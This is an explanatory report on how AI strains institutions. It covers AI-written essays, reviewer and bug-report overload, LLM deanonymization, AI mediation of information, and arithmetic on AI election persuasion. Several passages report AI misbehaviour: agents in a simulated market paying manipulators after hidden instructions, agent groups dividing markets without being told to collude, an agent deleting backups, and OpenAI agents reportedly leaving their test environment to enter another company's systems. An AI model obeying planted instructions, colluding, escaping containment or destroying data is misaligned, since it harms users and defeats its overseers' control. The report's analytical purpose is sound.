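Readers can sometimes adapt to AI-written text. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) examines 7,462 applications to a US master's programme in public policy. The programme banned AI-written essays, but by 2025 a commercial detector flagged at least one essay from 56% of applicants as mostly AI-written. AI improved the essays, mainly in grammar, style and clarity. Even so, in the 2023 and 2024 admissions rounds, applicants who used it were about 3.5 percentage points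 less likely to be admitted than otherwise similar applicants. The comparison adjusts for many differences between applicants, but can't rule out those that the application files don't record.

The admissions staff seem to have recognised some of the AI writing and marked it down, but they weren't very good at it. Given one AI-written essay and one human-written essay, they would have rated the AI-written one as more suspicious about 70% of the time. Roughly a third of the essays they thought were probably AI-written were human work, according to the detector. An applicant who writes every word can therefore still be marked down. The programme overhauled its admissions process after seeing the results.

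Examiners did worse in another study, a field experiment at a UK university cited in *AI and the Market for Signals* (2026). They missed almost all the AI-written exam answers and gave them better marks than the students' own.

Writing help doesn't always destroy information. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) describes a field experiment in which jobseekers received writing assistance that corrected their text without generating it. Employers hired them more often, paid them more, and seemed no less satisfied, which would make sense if bad spelling had been hiding good workers. Similarly, the employers in Galdin and Silbert's study paid for tailoring but not detectably for the generic qualities of the writing. The analyst therefore has to ask what readers were using the text to judge. AI ruins the text as a signal of effort, but help with the English may make it a better signal of ability.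 *When the Scaffold Stays On* also suggests that tests without AI could restore a signal's value, although the employer or university would then have to pay for supervision, whereas the difficulty of writing used to screen people for free.

### When checkers receive more than they can check

Suppose that an invented body can check 100 submissions a week. It receives 90, of which 30 are good, so it checks everything and finds all 30. AI then makes submissions easier to produce, and arrivals rise to 270 a week, of which 40 are good. The backlog now grows by 170 a week. If the staff pick submissions at random, the number of good ones they find each week is

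100 × 40/270 ≈ 15

So the body finds half as many good submissions as before, even though more good ones are arriving. Checking in order of arrival doesn't help, because the mix in the queue is the same. After ten weeks, 1,700 submissions are waiting, and a new one will wait 17 weeks to be checked.

A quick screen before the full check can greatly change how many good submissions the staff find. If it removes 80% of the bad submissions and wrongly removes 10% of the good ones, 82 remain each week. The staff can check them all and find 36 good ones, more than before AI. If it removes only half of the bad submissions and still loses 10% of the good ones, 151 remain, which is too many to check, and the staff find about 24 good ones. The quality of the screen therefore matters as much as the number of submissions, and submitters will learn to write for the screen.

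The example also assumes that the staff keep working at the same rate. *The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026) models reviewers as volunteers who give time according to how much they expect it to contribute to science. In the example, each hour of checking now turns up fewer good submissions, so some volunteers might leave. If capacity fell to 80 a week, the body would find only 12 good submissions.

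#### Papers

arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The first doubling took eight years and the second took two. An analyst estimating AI's contribution should subtract the earlier growth, and should also remember that the number of papers is not the amount of work. The September 2026 submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets. Xataka's *El mayor repositorio científico del mundo ha colapsado tras recibir 40.000 pre-prints* (2026) puts the number of volunteer moderators at between 150 and 300. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, blames a small number of authors who send in many weak papers and so delay good ones by days or weeks, according to *AI 灌水稿激增* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家.

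arXiv has also raised the price of carelessness. As CERN Courier (2026) reports, authors risk a year's suspension if a paper contains unmistakable signs of unchecked AI output, such as references to papers that don't exist. Some authors make it easy. Shah (2026), in *Self-confessed Fabrications and Rise of TBDs*, listed 20 submissions to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, that contained blanks or stated that some of their reported results were placeholders. He cautions that this doesn't prove that AI was involved or that anyone meant to deceive. A reviewer can reject such a paper in a minute. A paper with invented numbers and no confession would take far longer to catch.

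Conferences have to review papers in depth, so their workload grows faster. NeurIPS, another big machine-learning conference, received 9,122 submissions in 2021 and 30,709 in 2026. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei, 2026) estimates that reviewing the 2026 submissions took 184,000 expert hours, assuming three two-hour reviews per paper.

Conference peer reviews were never very reliable. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two separate committees judge the same sample of papers, and both times the second committee rejected about half of what the first had accepted. Arbitrary decisions at conferences are therefore not necessarily caused by AI.

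Arbuzov and colleagues simulated some of the remedies. ICLR's new restriction on authors who have never published at a major venue would reduce reviewing hours by about 4%, and three quarters of the papers it blocked would have a lead author who had only just entered the field. They prefer a system in which each submission supplies an author to help with reviewing. These authors first rank short summaries, and only the top-ranked papers get full reviews. In the simulation, this takes a little over half of today's hours and accepts more of the strong papers. The design is promising because reviewing capacity grows with the number of submissions, but nobody has measured how well authors would rank summaries at a conference like ICLR, so the simulation has to assume it.

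Checkers can also use AI themselves. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes how AAAI, a conference whose submissions rose from about 15,000 to over 30,000 in a year, gave each of 22,977 papers one clearly labelled AI review in addition to the human ones. Other reviewers have used AI less openly. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) cites a finding that AI generated 21% of the reviews for one major AI conference. An overloaded institution may therefore seem to be coping when its checkers have stopped checking and haven't said so.

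#### Proofs

A correct mathematical result can still be a burden. RMF24's *Upadek cennego archiwum. Naukowcy tracą kontrolę na rzecz AI?* quotes Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who says he now needs AI tools to pick out the valuable papers from each day's new ones. He complains mainly that AI-written papers explain things badly, so people don't understand the result even if it is right. Once someone has translated a proof into a formal language, software can verify it, so referees don't have to check each step. But readers still have to trust the tools and the people who operate them, and a verified proof that nobody can follow doesn't teach mathematicians much.

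#### Bug reports

curl is a free program for transferring data, with billions of installations and a small team of maintainers. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, gave a history of the flood in the slides for an October talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026). At first the AI-written reports were fiction, with functions that didn't exist and crashes that never happened. curl stopped paying rewards for reports on 1 February 2026. Later the reports became good, and there were even more of them. Each takes hours to days to assess, and the better ones take longer.

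In July, curl temporarily suspended vulnerability reporting, according to AISLE (2026), a company that sells AI security scanning. In late October, about ten new reports were arriving each day, and Stenberg wrote in his weekly update, *Daniel's week* (24 October 2026), that he had spent most of the week sorting them. At that point, the team had thirteen confirmed vulnerabilities waiting. On 5 November, a scanning service that curl had asked to join, run by the AI company Anthropic, sent a single automated email listing 45 more claimed vulnerabilities (Stenberg, 2026, *curl on OSS-Scanner*). The service rated 44 of them as low severity.

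OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, has had a similar year. *AI is Finding More Vulnerabilities But Open Source Needs More People*, an Infosecurity Magazine article by one of its staff, says that reports and enquiries rose from about nine a month in 2025 to as many as 70. Of a little over 400 vulnerability reports in twelve months, 43 led to an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. The rest took about as much expert time, and sometimes more, because it is often harder to show that a flaw can't be exploited than to show that it can.

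Software maintainers can't ration reports as arXiv rations papers. Delaying a good paper for three weeks is a nuisance, but if a report of a real vulnerability waits that long, an attacker might find the vulnerability with the same tools. People often advise Stenberg to ignore anything made with AI. He replies in *ignore the slop* (Stenberg, 2026) that the reports are typically accurate and that ignoring them would leave users exposed.

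curl has instead found more checkers. Since 26 October it has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public, where anyone can help to assess and fix them. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, presents the change as a survival measure. It has an obvious cost, since attackers can read the reports too, but over 90% of recent submissions were below high severity. For code that people offer to add to curl, where waiting is safer, the project did set a cap of two open contributions per person.

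More reports also lead maintainers to fix more flaws, so an estimate of the harm from overload should count both the fixed vulnerabilities they would otherwise have missed and those still waiting in the queue.

### When scattered facts become cheap to connect

Someone who writes about their divorce or their employer under a made-up name usually leaves clues, such as their city, profession and former university. A skilled investigator could often work out who they are. Most people are safe because nobody would spend a day identifying them.

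*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of that protection is left. The researchers took 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, removed the direct identifiers, and asked an AI agent with web access who each person was. It named 226 of them correctly (67%) and named the wrong person 25 times. A more realistic test used interview transcripts from which a company had already removed identifying details. There, the agent seems to have identified 9 of 33 scientists, though the researchers couldn't fully verify those matches.

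Lermen and colleagues stress that the edited profiles were much easier to identify than most pseudonymous ones, because people who link to their own LinkedIn page aren't hiding. The 67% is therefore a poor estimate of the risk to a careful whistleblower. The cost of $1 to $4 per attempt transfers better to other settings. Each attempt took minutes, while a human investigator might need hours. The agent used the same clues an investigator would, so AI's advantage in this domain is again throughput rather than insight.

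At those prices, trying to identify all 10,000 members of a support forum would cost $10,000 to $40,000. If an investigator charged $50 an hour and needed three hours per person, the same job would cost $1.5 million. A government could always have paid that, but an angry company or a moderately rich stalker could pay the lower price. An analyst should therefore ask who can now afford the search, as well as whether it is possible.

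Wrong answers cause a separate harm. In the Hacker News test, one in ten of the names the agent gave was wrong, and a person wrongly named as the author of a post may have trouble proving that they didn't write it. The proportion of wrong names could be higher on a real forum, where many members have no identity that the agent could find.

Practical obscurity is harder to restore than a signal that takes effort to produce or a manageable queue. A university can change next year's entrance test, but people wrote their old posts assuming they would be hard to find, and copies may be anywhere.

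### What happened in chess and Go

Losing a human advantage does not always damage the institutions built on it. Programs now play chess and Go much better than people do, yet people still play and watch chess in enormous numbers, and they follow human champions rather than the programs.

*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. For each move, it used the program KataGo to compare the player's chance of winning after that move with the chance after the move KataGo would have chosen. By this measure, human play hardly improved for 66 years, then improved sharply after AlphaGo beat a world champion in 2016 and strong programs became available in 2017.

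Players also left familiar sequences earlier in the game. Before 2016, moves that departed from these sequences were on average 0.61 points worse than other moves on the researchers' quality index. Afterwards, they were only about 0.09 points worse.

The players might have memorised the machine's moves, so Shin and colleagues looked for improvement in moves that memorisation couldn't explain. About 60% of human moves differed from KataGo's choice, and those had improved too. So had moves 21 to 50, by which point almost every game has reached a position that nobody has seen before. Memorisation therefore can't be the whole explanation. But the study used KataGo to measure the quality of every move, so part of the improvement may be that people now play in a style that programs rate highly. The study also covers only professionals, who have strong reasons to learn from a better player. It doesn't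 cover people who let a machine do the task for them and may lose skill as a result.

Cheating is the main damage to chess, since a phone can now find better moves than any human player. Organisers ban phones, search players and delay broadcasts so that accomplices can't follow the game live. Online, where nobody can search the player, sites compare moves with those of strong programs and close suspicious accounts. This catches people who copy a program move after move, but a strong player who uses one only once, at the critical moment, is much harder to detect.

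Several features of the games made this adaptation possible. Spectators want to see people compete, so a better machine isn't a substitute. Organisers control the venue and can keep machines out. Players can learn from programs, which evaluate any move quickly and fairly reliably. A player faces one opponent at a time, so a computer's ability to play many games at once gives no advantage. And a player who loses to a cheat loses only a game and perhaps some prize money, so organisers have time to improve their rules.

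Supervised exams share the most important of these features, because a university wants to know what the student can do and can control the exam room. Job applications written at home don't share them, and although an employer can set a supervised test, it mainly wants the work done and may not care whether the worker uses AI to do it. In software security, a maintainer can often run a reported attack and judge it quickly, but throughput matters a great deal and nobody can exclude AI systems. Pseudonymous writers have none of these protections. Nobody supervises attempts to identify them, and they may not learn of an attempt until after it has harmed them.

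## How to map the places where AI stands between people online

The third step of the analysis is to find where each form of AI mediation occurs in the activity under study, and how many people it reaches. The four forms are ranking what people see, answering their questions, writing their messages and acting for them. Someone planning a weekend in Ghent might meet all four before leaving home. A video app recommends a clip of the canals, a chatbot tells her which districts are quiet, an email tool drafts her question to a hotel, and an agent (an AI system that carries out tasks in several steps) books the train.

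### The four forms

| Form | Who controls it | What the user can check | Figure that shows its reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | The platform, and advertisers who pay for a position | The items on the screen, but not the ones left out | Share of what people view that they found through a ranked list or feed |
| Answering | The model's developer, and whoever runs the search index behind it | The cited sources, if there are any | Share of people who ask AI about the subject |
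| Writing | The developer, and the company that builds the tool into its product | Every word before sending, but not what they would have written alone | Share of messages that contain AI text, weighted by how many people read them |
| Acting | The developer, the user who sets the task, and the websites that admit or block the agent | The result, but rarely the options the agent rejected | Share of completed purchases, bookings or applications |

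The easiest way to draw the map is to start from a decision, such as choosing a pension or a candidate, and work backwards through everything the person read, asked, wrote and delegated. The analyst fills in a row for each point where AI was involved.

One company can hold several rows. Google ranks web pages, writes the AI summaries above them, offers to draft emails in Gmail and released an agent in October 2026. A user who doubts the summary and scrolls down to the links is still relying on Google. Belson (2025), in *The 2025 Cloudflare Radar Year in Review*, reports that nearly 90% of the visits that search engines sent to websites on Cloudflare's network came from Google. (Cloudflare delivers and protects websites for millions of customers.)

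The third column lists what users *can* check, which may be very different from what they do check. *RADAR* (Jordan, Peixoto and Ramos-Maqueda, 2026), a World Bank study discussed below, cites Pew Research Center data showing that Americans clicked a source cited in Google's AI summary in 1% of the visits where one appeared. An analyst who writes "users can verify the answer" in a risk assessment should add how many do.

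### Counting AI's share of online activity

Most figures for automated web traffic come from companies that sell protection against it, and these companies count different things. *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right* (Osmonbekov, 2026) compares counts from Cloudflare and the security company Thales. *AI bots now account for 13% of all web traffic* (Benjamin, 2026) reports a count by the data company 51Degrees. *Only 1 in 500 Visitors Is an AI Agent (So Far)* (Packer, 2026) gives results from Packer's own detection service, Telltale Bot.

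| Share | What it is a share of | Counted by |
|---|---|---|
| 57.5% bots of all kinds | Requests for web pages, June 2026 | Cloudflare |
| 53% bots of all kinds | Traffic that Thales observed in 2025 | Thales |
| 44% bots of all kinds | 9.8 million visitors over 30 days to November 2026, counting only software that can run a page's scripts | Telltale Bot |
| 13% AI bots | Web traffic, September 2026 | 51Degrees |
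| 4.2% AI bots, without Google's main crawler | Requests for web pages, average for 2025 | Cloudflare |
| 0.2% AI agents acting for a person | The same 9.8 million visitors | Telltale Bot |

The 57.5% and 0.2% figures may both be accurate, so people can choose whichever one suits their wish to frighten or reassure. Most bots are old-fashioned programs that index pages, compare prices or look for security holes, and they don't stand between a person and anything else. Packer's sample covers only a few dozen customers, and websites with a bot problem are more likely to sign up for his service or Cloudflare's.

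The claim that bots overtook people in June 2026 also depends on the measure. In Belson's figures, people made about 43% of page requests at the start of 2025 and 47% on 2 December, so bots already made most of the requests on both dates.

Even a perfect count of requests wouldn't measure mediation. An assistant might fetch twenty pages to answer a question for which a person would have opened three, while someone who reads an AI summary and closes the browser produces no visit. The traffic measure that comes closest to tracking AI answers is what Cloudflare calls "user action" crawling, in which a bot fetches a page because somebody has just asked a chatbot a question. It grew more than fifteenfold during 2025, but crawling to collect training data, at its peak, was still up to 32 times larger.

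#### Agents

Growth rates for agent traffic are very high because it started from almost nothing. HUMAN Security, a bot-detection company, found that AI-driven traffic nearly tripled during 2025. Osmonbekov reports from the same research that traffic from agents that click links and fill in forms grew by 7,851%. According to *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web* (2026), those agents still made up only 1.7% of AI-driven traffic that year.

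The word "agent" is confusing here too. Help Net Security's *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta* (2026) reports that the security company DataDome counted nearly 25 billion "AI agent" requests in the third quarter of 2026. Half of them came from two Meta crawlers that gather pages in bulk. Requests from agents that use a browser, the kind that might book a train, rose nearly fivefold, from 12.5 million in August to 58.2 million in September. The September figure was still less than 1% of an average month's total.

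In October, Meta's Muse made 59% of the AI agent requests that reached sites protected by HUMAN Security, and OpenAI's agents made about 30%, according to Search Engine Journal's *Meta's Muse Now Sends Most AI Agent Requests One Security Firm Sees*. Meta had launched Muse only in September. An error or a deliberate bias in one product could therefore affect most agent users at once.

In the same data, 85% of agents' requests to these sites went to product and search pages and 1.9% to checkout and payment pages. Packer cites a Microsoft study in which 25% of agent *sessions* reached a checkout. The 1.9% and 25% figures could describe the same behaviour. If a quarter of sessions reach the checkout once and an average session makes 13 requests, checkout pages receive 0.25 / 13 of requests, or 1.9%. Neither figure measures completed orders.

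All of these are probably undercounts. Meta says that Muse's browsing will look like the user's own activity to websites. An agent can sign its requests so that a site can verify who sent them, but half of Muse's requests on DataDome's network on 10 November carried no signature.

#### Shopping

Analysts need to know what share of visits to online shops comes from AI, which a growth rate alone doesn't show. Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) reports that visits to US shops from AI sources rose by 91% in a year. Search Engine Journal's *Cyber Monday AI Visits Converted 72% Better Than Other Traffic* (2026) explains that Adobe counts people who click a link in an AI service, and that Adobe didn't give their share of total visits. The 91% rise could mean that AI's share grew from 1% to about 2%, or from 10% to nearly 20%.

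Adobe also reported that these visitors were 72% more likely to buy. etailment's *KI-Shopping* (2026) contrasts this with data from the analytics company Quantum Metric for the five days before Cyber Monday, when 3.01% of AI-referred visits ended in a purchase, compared with 3.82% of all visits. The two companies track different shops on different days. Even if Adobe is right, its figure doesn't show that AI persuades people to buy, because someone who has already compared six kettles with a chatbot arrives closer to a decision than someone who tapped on an advert.

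#### AI-written pages and AI answers

The most useful counts of AI-written pages date from 2025. Ahrefs, which sells search-marketing tools, ran a detector on 900,000 pages that were new in April of that year for *74% of New Webpages Include AI Content*. Only 2.5% appeared to be entirely AI-written, so most of the 74% mixed human and AI text. Graphite, a marketing firm, examined 65,000 English-language articles for *More Articles Are Now Created by AI Than Humans* (2025) and classed about half of the newest as mainly AI-written. But it found that humans wrote most of the articles that ranked in Google's results. An estimate of influence needs to measure what people read, not just what is published. Both studies depend on detectors, which make mistakes.

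The Pew study that Jordan and colleagues cite tracked the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. About 18% of their Google searches produced an AI summary, and 58% of the participants saw at least one. Searchers clicked through to a website in 8% of visits when there was a summary and in 15% when there wasn't. Part of that difference may be due to what people searched for, since Google is more likely to show a summary for "how long do you boil an egg" than for a particular shop. The share of searches that produce a summary has surely risen since then.

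### What goes wrong at each point

#### Answers about the news

The largest test of AI answers about current events is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked the consumer versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity news questions in 14 languages. They rated around 3,000 answers on accuracy, sourcing, context, and whether the assistant separated opinion from fact.

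The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of answers. The most common were serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attribution, which appeared in 31%. Major accuracy problems affected 20%, and some answers still named Francis as pope after his death. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers.

These results have several limitations. The assistants were asked to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, which makes sourcing harder than in ordinary use. The people marking the answers worked for organisations that compete with AI for readers. There was also no human baseline, such as how often a person who skims headlines for a minute comes away with something wrong. The models of mid-2025 are now old, so 45% is a poor estimate for the end of 2026.

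Multiplying a chatbot error rate by the number of people who use chatbots gives an estimate of how many people receive errors. The Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2025* found that 7% of the people it surveyed used chatbots for news each week. In a country of 10 million adults with the same rate, that is 700,000 people. If each asks one question a week and 20% of answers contain a major inaccuracy, 140,000 people receive one each week. This estimate doesn't measure how many of them believe the error or would have picked up a similar one elsewhere.

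The UK AI Security Institute tried to answer the last question. In its experiments, people who researched political issues with a chatbot gained accurate beliefs and lost false ones almost exactly as much as people who searched the internet themselves. The institute adds that other studies have found otherwise. Both results can be true, because an assistant can garble a source in many answers and still leave people better informed than before.

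#### Help with writing

An AI tool that finishes people's sentences can also change what they think. Jakesch and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*. They asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an assistant instructed to favour one side, and others wrote alone. The assistant used GPT-3, a model that predates ChatGPT. People with a biased assistant were more likely to argue for its side in the post, and their answers to a survey afterwards leaned the same way.

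Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues followed this up in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, with two preregistered experiments on 2,582 people, on topics including the death penalty and fracking. Participants' attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position, and most noticed neither the bias nor its effect on them.

They also tested whether the effect came simply from reading new arguments, and whether a warning would reduce it. Similar suggestions shown as ordinary text moved participants less than the writing assistant did, so something about composing with the tool matters, perhaps that people come to regard the sentence as their own. Warnings didn't help, either before or after the task. An analyst therefore shouldn't count a label such as "AI suggestions may be biased" as a defence unless someone has shown that it works for the tool in question.

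Both studies used deliberately biased assistants on subjects where many people have no firm view. They show what the company behind a writing tool could do, but not how much ordinary tools do by accident.

#### Agents that choose

When an agent chooses for its user, its own biases matter. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, asked language models to choose between two products, two academic papers or two films, one described by a person and the other by a model. The models consistently favoured the item described by a model. GPT-4 picked the product with the AI-written advert 89% of the time, while human raters picked it 36% of the time.

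There were only 13 human raters, so the second figure is rough, but the gap is large. A potter who writes her own product descriptions might lose sales to a competitor who uses a chatbot, even if human customers prefer her writing. The sensible response is to use a chatbot too, which wouldn't improve the products but would spread AI text further.

Marketplace's *AI agents that shop for you are changing how retail advertising works* (2026) reports that shopping agents are less susceptible to adverts designed for people. That could benefit shoppers, but the study by Laurito and colleagues suggests that sellers will look for whatever does influence agents.

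*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a study by Microsoft researchers, simulates a market in which 100 customer agents search for restaurants and home repairs, negotiate with 300 business agents and pay. With ideal search results, the best models came close to the best possible outcome for customers. With realistic search, the same models did considerably worse, and offering them more options didn't help.

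All the models also strongly tended to accept the first offer. A business gained 10 to 30 times more from replying quickly than from being better. People do this too, though to a lesser degree, as when they hire the first plumber to call back. In a market of agents with this habit, businesses would spend money on faster replies rather than better work.

The researchers also let dishonest businesses try to manipulate the customers' agents, with tricks ranging from fake awards to hidden instructions in the text. Under the strongest attack, some models, including GPT-4o, sent all their payments to the manipulators, while Claude Sonnet 4 resisted. Developers have since replaced most of these models, and newer ones may well be less likely to accept the first quote and harder to manipulate. But assuming so without repeating the test would be unwise, because standard benchmarks don't measure whether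 an agent waits for a second quote.

Testing agents one at a time could miss the problem. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which groups of agents developed shared biases that no single agent had, followed confident peers when unsure, and divided markets among themselves without being told to collude. The paper acknowledges that most of these simulations were small or artificial. They are weak evidence about what real markets will do, but they are a reason to test groups of agents before a million people use the same agent.

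### What people gain

The same form of mediation that creates the agent-market risks also brings some of the strongest benefits. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* that agents could give ordinary people the kind of help the wealthy get from lawyers, brokers and personal assistants. An agent can compare the small print of ten insurance policies, cancel a forgotten subscription or challenge an unfair charge.

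It could also find other people with the same complaint. Suppose that a bank wrongly charges 200,000 customers £6 each. Few of them will spend an hour recovering £6, so the bank keeps most of £1.2 million. If their agents recognise the pattern and file a joint complaint, the bank has a reason to stop. (The ombudsman may then receive more complaints than it can read, which is the overload problem from the previous section.)

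Pattison and colleagues also point out that much of the web already steers people's attention for someone else's profit, so the right comparison for an agent is a feed or a page of adverts, rather than a neutral source of information, which hardly exists.

Websites can do a great deal to prevent all this by blocking agents or quietly giving them a worse service, and existing law largely allows it. A US court issued a preliminary injunction in Amazon's case against the AI company Perplexity, and the emerging standard requires an agent to have permission from both the website and the user. Pattison and colleagues propose that anyone entitled to use a service should normally be able to send an agent, that both sides should be open about what they are doing, and that a site should restrict agents only as far as needed to prevent a concrete harm. One of them works at an AI company, which has an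 interest in access. Openness also looks hard to achieve while half of the requests from the most popular agent arrive without a signature.

AI mediation may help most in public services. The people who struggle most with official websites often already rely on someone else, such as an accountant or an assistant in an internet café. Jordan and colleagues cite a Google study of 15 million AI conversations, in which the share about government services and civic duties was nearly twenty times the share of time Americans spend on them. About half of those conversations happened outside standard working hours, when public offices are closed.

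*RADAR* measured how well AI helps people use public services in 166 countries. In one part, four AI models answered simple questions in English about 20 services, such as renewing a driving licence. In the other, AI agents searched in the local language for the official page for getting a birth certificate, or for a passport if that search failed. Every country scored higher for answers than for access, and the gap was no smaller in rich countries. When a site blocked an agent, the user learned only that the task had failed.

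The two scores come from different marking schemes, so the size of the gap doesn't mean much by itself. The answer score also rewards citing an official source rather than being right, because checking the rules for 20 services in 166 countries would have been an enormous job. AI models did the marking. Their marks for single answers agreed only moderately, but their country rankings were almost identical, so the ranking is the more reliable result.

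### An election with 10 million voters

A persuader has a goal, needs the other person's attention and usually faces an opponent. A mediator already has the person's attention, may have no goal at all, and can shift opinion by leaving something out. It therefore doesn't need the skill of the AI that out-argued expert debaters in the persuasion experiments, and even a tiny bias can matter if the mediator reaches enough people.

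Take an invented election with 10 million voters. The number of votes moved is

votes = voters × reach × shift

where *reach* is the share of voters affected and *shift* is the share of those who change their vote. A campaign's chatbot that reaches 5% of voters and shifts them by 2 points moves 10,000,000 × 0.05 × 0.02, or 10,000 votes. A popular assistant with a slight bias that reaches 60% and shifts them by 0.2 points moves 10,000,000 × 0.6 × 0.002, or 12,000 votes. The effect on each person is ten times smaller, and the total is larger. If these voters switch directly from one candidate to the other, the gap between the candidates changes by twice as much.

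The calculation is simple, and its inputs are guesses. How well do they hold up?

#### Shift

The 2 points for the chatbot are plausible, at least in theory. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, had AI argue for a candidate in conversations with voters before three national elections. Among 2,306 participants in the United States in 2024, the AI favouring Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and the AI favouring Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, opposing voters shifted by about 10 points.

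However, a shift on a preference scale doesn't always change a vote. A Trump supporter whose rating of Harris's side moves from 10 to 14 will still vote for Trump. Only people near the middle are likely to switch, so putting the 3.9 straight into the formula would be a mistake.

The 0.2 points for the assistant are harder to defend, because nobody has measured such a thing. The arithmetic explains why. To have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of *d* points in a close two-way vote, an experiment needs about

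2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 50² / *d*²

people in each group. For a shift of 2 points, that is 9,800. For a shift of 0.2 points, it is 980,000, or almost two million people in total. Measuring how people feel before and after would reduce the number, but university researchers are still unlikely to run a study of that size. A company with hundreds of millions of users could do it in an afternoon. The public therefore depends on the mediator, or on a regulator with access to its systems, to find out whether the mediator is biased.

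#### Reach

To reach 5% of 10 million voters, a chatbot must have political conversations with 500,000 people. Lin and colleagues paid their participants, but a campaign can't easily get that many busy people to talk to its software for ten minutes, even though computing power is cheap.

The 60% reach for the assistant is close to the share of Pew's participants who saw an AI summary in a month, but most of those summaries had nothing to do with politics. The UK AI Security Institute surveyed nearly 2,500 voters and found that 32% of chatbot users, or 13% of eligible voters, had used a chatbot to research election topics in the week before the 2024 general election. With a reach of 13%, the biased assistant moves only 2,600 votes and would need a shift of 0.77 points to match the campaign's 10,000. More people probably ask AI about politics now, so both 13% and 60% are worth trying.

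#### Persistence

The persuasive effect of a conversation fades. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 people in Britain. One month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained. In the 2026 study of AI and expert persuaders, about 15% remained after five to ten months. If the campaign's conversations take place a month before the election and 40% of the shift remains, the 10,000 votes become 4,000.

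This favours the mediator, since people go back to the same assistant every week until polling day and it can renew any effect that fades.

#### Rivals

If one campaign uses a chatbot to persuade voters, its rival has reason to do the same. The UK AI Security Institute reports that small open models, which anyone can download, can be about as persuasive as much larger ones after training for persuasion, so both campaigns will be able to afford a chatbot. If the rival's chatbot reaches 4% of voters and shifts them by the same 2 points, it moves 8,000 votes the other way, and the net effect is 2,000 votes.

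*The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018) combined 49 field experiments and estimated that campaign contact had an average effect of about zero on Americans' choice of candidate. Voters in a general election already know which party they prefer, and they hear from all sides. The experiments covered canvassers, phone calls and adverts, so AI conversations might do better, but a laboratory result far above zero deserves suspicion until someone repeats it during a real campaign.

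Nothing automatically counters a biased assistant, because the other party may not know that the bias exists. Competition between assistants can help if their biases differ. The table shows what happens if 40% of voters use one assistant and 20% use another that is biased in the opposite direction.

| Case | Reach | Shift on election day | Votes moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign chatbot | 5% | 2 points | 10,000 |
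| The same, a month earlier | 5% | 0.8 points | 4,000 |
| The same, a month earlier, with a rival at 4% | 5% and 4% | 0.8 points each way | 800 |
| Biased assistant | 60% | 0.2 points | 12,000 |
| The same, only people who ask about the election | 13% | 0.2 points | 2,600 |
| Two assistants with opposite biases | 40% and 20% | 0.2 points each way | 4,000 |

The results run from 800 to 12,000, and either source of influence can be the larger one. Reporting only the first and fourth rows would determine the conclusion in advance. The mediator's lead depends mostly on whether the assistant has a consistent lean and whether competing assistants lean the same way, neither of which outsiders can currently observe. Competing assistants might share a lean, since developers train them on much of the same text.

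Vote totals from the November 2026 elections can't settle the question, because nobody knows what they would have been without AI. A campaign could run a better test, like those in the canvassing studies, by offering its chatbot in randomly chosen neighbourhoods and comparing the official results there with those elsewhere. Assistants are harder to test this way, because people everywhere already use them and only the companies that run them can randomly vary what they say.

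## How to compare AI with criminals, states, companies and automated markets

A *disruptive actor* is a person, group, organisation or automated system whose actions can damage institutions or many people at once. Criminals, states, companies and trading programs could all do this long before chatbots existed, and societies developed policing, treaties, company law and market rules in response. The fourth step of the analysis is to compare an AI system with these older actors, feature by feature, to find out which of those defences still work.

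### Who wanted the harm

The analyst should first ask who, if anyone, wanted the harm, because the answer affects whom authorities can deter and whom victims can sue.

An AI system may be *the tool of an existing actor*, as when a fraud gang uses a chatbot to write its messages. The gang supplies the goal, so police can still look for the gang, and the analyst needs to find out how much more the gang can do than before.

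An AI system may also *act outside its instructions*. For example, an agent asked to free up space on an office server might delete the backups. In such cases there is no criminal to deter, so prevention depends on the developer and on whoever gave the agent access. *Autonomous Cyberattacks* (Khaama Press, 2026) reports that in July 2026, experimental OpenAI agents left their test environment and got into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face.

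Finally, *many systems may together produce an outcome that nobody chose*. Suppose a million people's AI assistants read the same rumour about a bank, and each moves its owner's savings elsewhere. The bank fails, although every assistant did what its owner wanted.

An AI system that does what its users want is a tool, however much of the work it does itself. In *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, Otto (2026) reports on exploit_agent, a system that found software flaws and attacked them without a person directing each step. It was still a tool because it did what the hackers wanted.

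### The comparison

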